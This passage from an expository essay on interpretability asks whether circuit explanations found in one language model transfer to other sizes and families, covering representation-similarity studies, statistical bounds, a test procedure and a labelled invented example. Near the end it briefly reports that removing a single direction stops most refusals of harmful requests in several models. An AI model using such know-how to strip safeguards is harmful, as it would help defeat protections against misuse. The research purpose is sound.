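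Closeness in size doesn't predict successful transfer in this table. The 0.5B Qwen model predicted the 3B model's circuit better than the 1.5B model did. Mapping each Llama 1B layer to the Llama 3B layers at the same relative depth worked no better than an untrained mapping on any of six tasks.

In the study of circuit size described earlier, He and colleagues found another case where model size is a poor guide. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest set of heads that carried the answer more than 90% of the time had three heads in the 0.5B model, two in the 1.5B model and three in the 3B model. Someone who had tested only the smallest and largest models would probably have predicted three heads for the 1.5B model too. The 90% threshold may exaggerate the difference, as it may have done between seeds, but a claim about an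 exact number of heads still needs to be tested in each model.

The effect of attention design on transfer is harder to assess because the families Venkatesh compared also differ in other ways. A different design is a reason to doubt that an explanation will transfer, but sharing a design is only weak evidence that it will.

### Equal accuracy

Low accuracy on the task is a good reason to expect an explanation to fail on the target model, because a model that can't do the task has no working mechanism for the explanation to describe. High accuracy is much less informative. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 small recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

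Accuracy also depends on how the question is written. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits and 36.4% with English words. Within each model, they took the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for digits and checked how many also mattered for words. Models with more overlap did better on English words (a correlation of 0.75).

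A model almost always got a problem wrong when it hardly used its digit circuit, but using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer. The comparison was between formats within one model, so it doesn't show that the same holds between models. It does show that an explanation of addition in digits may not cover addition in words even in the source model, so a researcher should compare source and target on the same format.

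### Similar representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Part of the evidence is that larger vision and language models are more similar than smaller ones in which items they represent as close together. If the hypothesis is right, we might expect a concept in a small model to have a counterpart in a larger one.

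Their main measure finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both sets. For unrelated models and $n$ items, the expected overlap is only $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Other measures, such as CKA, compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise these similarity scores. For CKA, the score of two unrelated models grows roughly with the width of their activations divided by the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

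To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer corresponded to those in the other, recalculated the score many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. If a study reported the best match over all layers, they also took the best match after each shuffle. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures such as CKA, but models still matched in which items were neighbours, though not in how far apart those neighbours were.

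Researchers still disagree about what converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that four studies used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) says that measures of neighbours and measures of overall arrangement differ in more than scale, so it is hard to interpret differences between their results.

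### Do similar representations mean similar reasoning?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested this with 16 models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each problem, they recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and whether the model answered correctly. Their main comparisons average CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 smallest models.

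| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Both models wrong | 0.959 |
| Both models right | 0.897 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

The "decision" is the layer where a probe can first tell better than chance whether the model will answer correctly.

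Models had more similar representations on the problems they failed than on those they solved. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters barely changed the gap, and a measure based on nearest neighbours also showed more similarity on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). But the pattern was clear only in science and truthfulness. It was negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics, where similarity (CKA) was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

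The evidence doesn't support as sharp a boundary as Usama and Chang draw. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer, but that findings about later reasoning circuits probably won't. Their paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 it reports after the decision. And Tigges and colleagues found name movers, which act at the end of the Mary and John circuit, in every Pythia size they tested.

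Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly. It predicted this for other models with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers on average. Usama and Chang infer that models share this information without using it. That may be true, but the models might still share and use information about what the answer is, which the probe wasn't trained to detect.

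Only 10 of the 91 model pairs come from the same family, so we can learn little from the averages about models within a family. The absolute CKA values are also doubtful, because the activations have over a thousand dimensions and each difficulty group has only about 200 problems. Untrained models, which can't reason, had more similar representations than trained ones. High similarity may therefore be a good reason to try converting a direction for use in the target model, but it is poor evidence that the two models share a circuit.

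### A function tied to the training objective

Trott suggests that mechanisms closely tied to next-token prediction are more likely to recur, and this fits the evidence fairly well. Induction heads appear in almost every language model that researchers have examined, while the planning features in Qwen3 appear reliably only in larger models. But induction heads helped inspire the suggestion, so they are not an independent test of it.

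Usama and Chang offer a related explanation for the exception in mathematics. They suggest that successful models have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. They proposed this after seeing the result, and there is reason for caution, because small networks learned even the narrow task of modular addition in ways that differ enough to matter for some purposes.

### What a count of successes supports

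Suppose researchers have tested an explanation in $n$ independently trained models and it held in all of them. If it really fails in a share $q$ of such models, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on the share where it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
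| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If an explanation transfers to all five models tested, it could still fail in almost half of all such models, based on a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. With ten models tested, the bound is 26% if the explanation transfers to all of them and 39% if it fails in one. The source model shouldn't count as a success, because researchers built the explanation to fit it.

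Even these bounds require the tested models to be independent random draws from the population of interest. Models with a common parent are not independent. If three of five successes come from Llama models derived from the same 8B model, those three may count as only one independent success, which leaves three in total and a bound of 63%.

Researchers also choose sizes for convenience, usually small ones that fit on their hardware. Successes at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B can't bound the failure rate at 14B, because no 14B model could have been in the sample. Testing ten seeds of a 3B model would give a proper bound for further seeds of that model, but not for other sizes. If researchers publish successes more readily than failures, the true failure rate may be higher than any of these numbers.

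### A procedure

1. State the claim, its level (particular heads or the steps of an algorithm) and the models it covers.
2. Measure repeat agreement in the source model, changing the settings of the analysis as well as the prompts.
3. Fix the prompts, the settings and the pass mark before looking at any other model.
4. Choose a positive control, which is a mechanism the method should find in every model, such as induction. Choose a control intervention too, such as ablating random heads in the same layers.
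5. Test the nearest relatives first, such as another seed or the next size up. If the explanation fails there, a more distant model is a poor bet.
6. Test models on both sides of the target's size, so that the prediction doesn't depend on extending a trend.
7. Report every model tested, including failures and failed controls.

The settings in step 2 can greatly affect the conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed one model's behaviour on one task in 7,561 defensible ways. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour came from many components in early layers (41% of analyses) and that it came from a few components in late layers (28%). Two analyses chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time.

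Testing an explanation against a pass mark also requires enough prompts. He et al. examined claims that a set of heads carries the answer more often than some threshold, in cases where the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below it. Relying on the success rate from 100 prompts gave the wrong conclusion 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts still gave the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. They recommend a sequential test, which keeps drawing new prompts until the evidence is strong enough and limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. Each halving of the distance between the true rate and the threshold requires about four times as many prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes a similar approach for testing circuits and higher-level accounts of a model's algorithm.

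### An invented example

In this made-up example, a model family has separately trained models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A researcher has explained how the 3B model completes "Ana's parcel is red. Ben's parcel is blue. Ben will get the parcel that is". Linking heads connect each colour to its owner, and copying heads then find the colour linked to Ben and output it. The researcher wants to know whether the 14B model does the same.

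The researcher sets the pass marks in advance. A step passes if heads with the stated role account for at least 60% of the effect and random heads account for less than 15%. It fails if heads with the stated role account for less than 30% in every repeat, and anything in between is inconclusive. A model counts as having the same components if at least 80% of the heads in its circuit have a counterpart in the 3B circuit, meaning a head with the same role at a similar relative depth. Two circuits extracted from the 3B model itself match at 86% on this measure.

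| Model | Accuracy | Linking heads | Copying heads | Random heads | Heads with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, repeated | 96% | 82% | 79% | 4% | 86% |
| 1.5B | 91% | 80% | 73% | 6% | 71% |
| 7B | 98% | 77% | 75% | 5% | 62% |
| 32B | 99% | 70% | 68% | 7% | 41% |

The positive control also works in every model. The researcher predicts that the 14B model will follow the same steps with a different arrangement of heads. Three successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, so the researcher bases the prediction more on the fact that the explanation passed at both 7B and 32B, one smaller and one larger than 14B.

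The researcher then runs the same test on the 14B model. Linking heads account for 73% of the effect, copying heads for 70% and random heads for 6%. 49% of the heads have a counterpart. The verdict is "same algorithm only". The researcher can use the two steps to describe the 14B model, but can't use the 3B model's heads to decide which heads to monitor in the larger model.

Other results would have led to other verdicts:

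- Same components: both steps pass, and at least 80% of the heads have a counterpart.
- Different mechanism: the model does the task and the positive control works, but a step scores below 30% in every repeat.
- Undetermined: the positive control fails, a score falls between 30% and 60%, or the researcher can't get access to the 14B model's activations.

### Published tests for transfer across sizes

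Mechanistic Validity is a website that sets out a framework for judging claims about circuits. It names no authors. The framework divides the evidence into five kinds of validity and treats a claim as only as strong as the kind with the weakest support. The test in Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* finds circuits separately in GPT-2 small, medium and large, matches their components by role and relative depth, and calculates

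$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\phi(C_1)\cap C_2|}{|C_2|}$$

Here $C_1$ is the smaller model's circuit, $C_2$ is the larger model's, and $\phi$ is the matching. An overlap above 70% means the circuit doesn't depend on model size. Between 40% and 70%, the core transfers but the rest varies. Below 30%, the circuit is probably specific to one size. The page gives no interpretation for 30% to 40%, no reason for the cut-offs and no results.

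Fixed cut-offs don't account for how much circuits vary when extraction is repeated on the same model. Makou and colleagues found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385 between circuits extracted from Pythia-1.4B under the same conditions. For circuits of equal size, this is an overlap of about 56% by the formula above. Under the framework, that would count as variation with size, although both circuits come from the same model. The formula also divides only by the larger model's circuit, so a short circuit in the larger model scores 100% if it lies entirely inside the smaller model's matched circuit, no matter how much of that circuit it lacks.

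The framework's list of controls is more useful. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* calls for comparisons with random vectors, untrained models, other tasks and other seeds. Its *Case Studies* applies the framework to published claims, which seems to be the framework's only use so far.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes predicting which unseen models have a mechanism, intervening on it, and then testing the claim at a larger scale without changing any settings. In trials on small recurrent networks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new models, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The procedure can also reject claims, since 13 of Bugaud's 15 initial hypotheses failed to meet thresholds set in advance. Training hundreds of large language models for such a test would be too expensive, but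 researchers can still make predictions and fix settings before they examine the target model.

### Re-analysing every target

No predictor of transfer is very reliable. When a researcher has access to the weights, this is a strong argument for analysing every target model from scratch instead of predicting transfer, because testing a specific claim can take little compute. In one study, He and colleagues tested 223 claims that a small number of heads is enough for a task, in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. They also confirmed in five models that removing a single direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, which took only 120 to 200 queries per model once they had candidate directions.

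Stronger claims take more compute to support. Ruling out every pair of heads as a sufficient circuit took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Finding candidates also takes a lot of compute. The mapping in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* requires interventions in the target model during training, so it saves work only when someone reuses it for many tasks.

A new analysis can be wrong too, as the weak circuit found directly in Llama 3B suggests. A researcher who has predicted the result from a smaller model is more likely to notice the error. Researchers can also use predictions to decide which of many models or monitors to check first, as Duan did for probes. But if a mistake would have serious consequences and the weights are available, the researcher should test the claim in the target model, whatever the prediction.

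Outsiders can't do this for closed models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the company Martian, propose in *Position* that governments require developers to release a small open "analog" of each frontier model. The analog would share the frontier model's training data, have a similar design and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and learn partly by distillation from the larger model. They estimate that an 8B analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training the frontier model.

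The proposal would give outsiders a better source model than they have now, but Upadhyay and colleagues go too far when they claim that findings "reliably transfer" to much larger models. They base this claim partly on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and their main experiments convert steering vectors between models of at most 8 billion parameters. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its parent. Vitenko's conversion from 1.7B to 235B parameters covers a similar gap, but it involved only one direction and no circuits.

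The developer would also have to convert any directions itself or give outsiders access to the large model's activations. Outsiders could use an analog to develop explanations and make predictions, which the developer could then test in the large model. Until someone runs that test, the verdict for the closed model is "undetermined", even if the explanation has held in every smaller model in the family.
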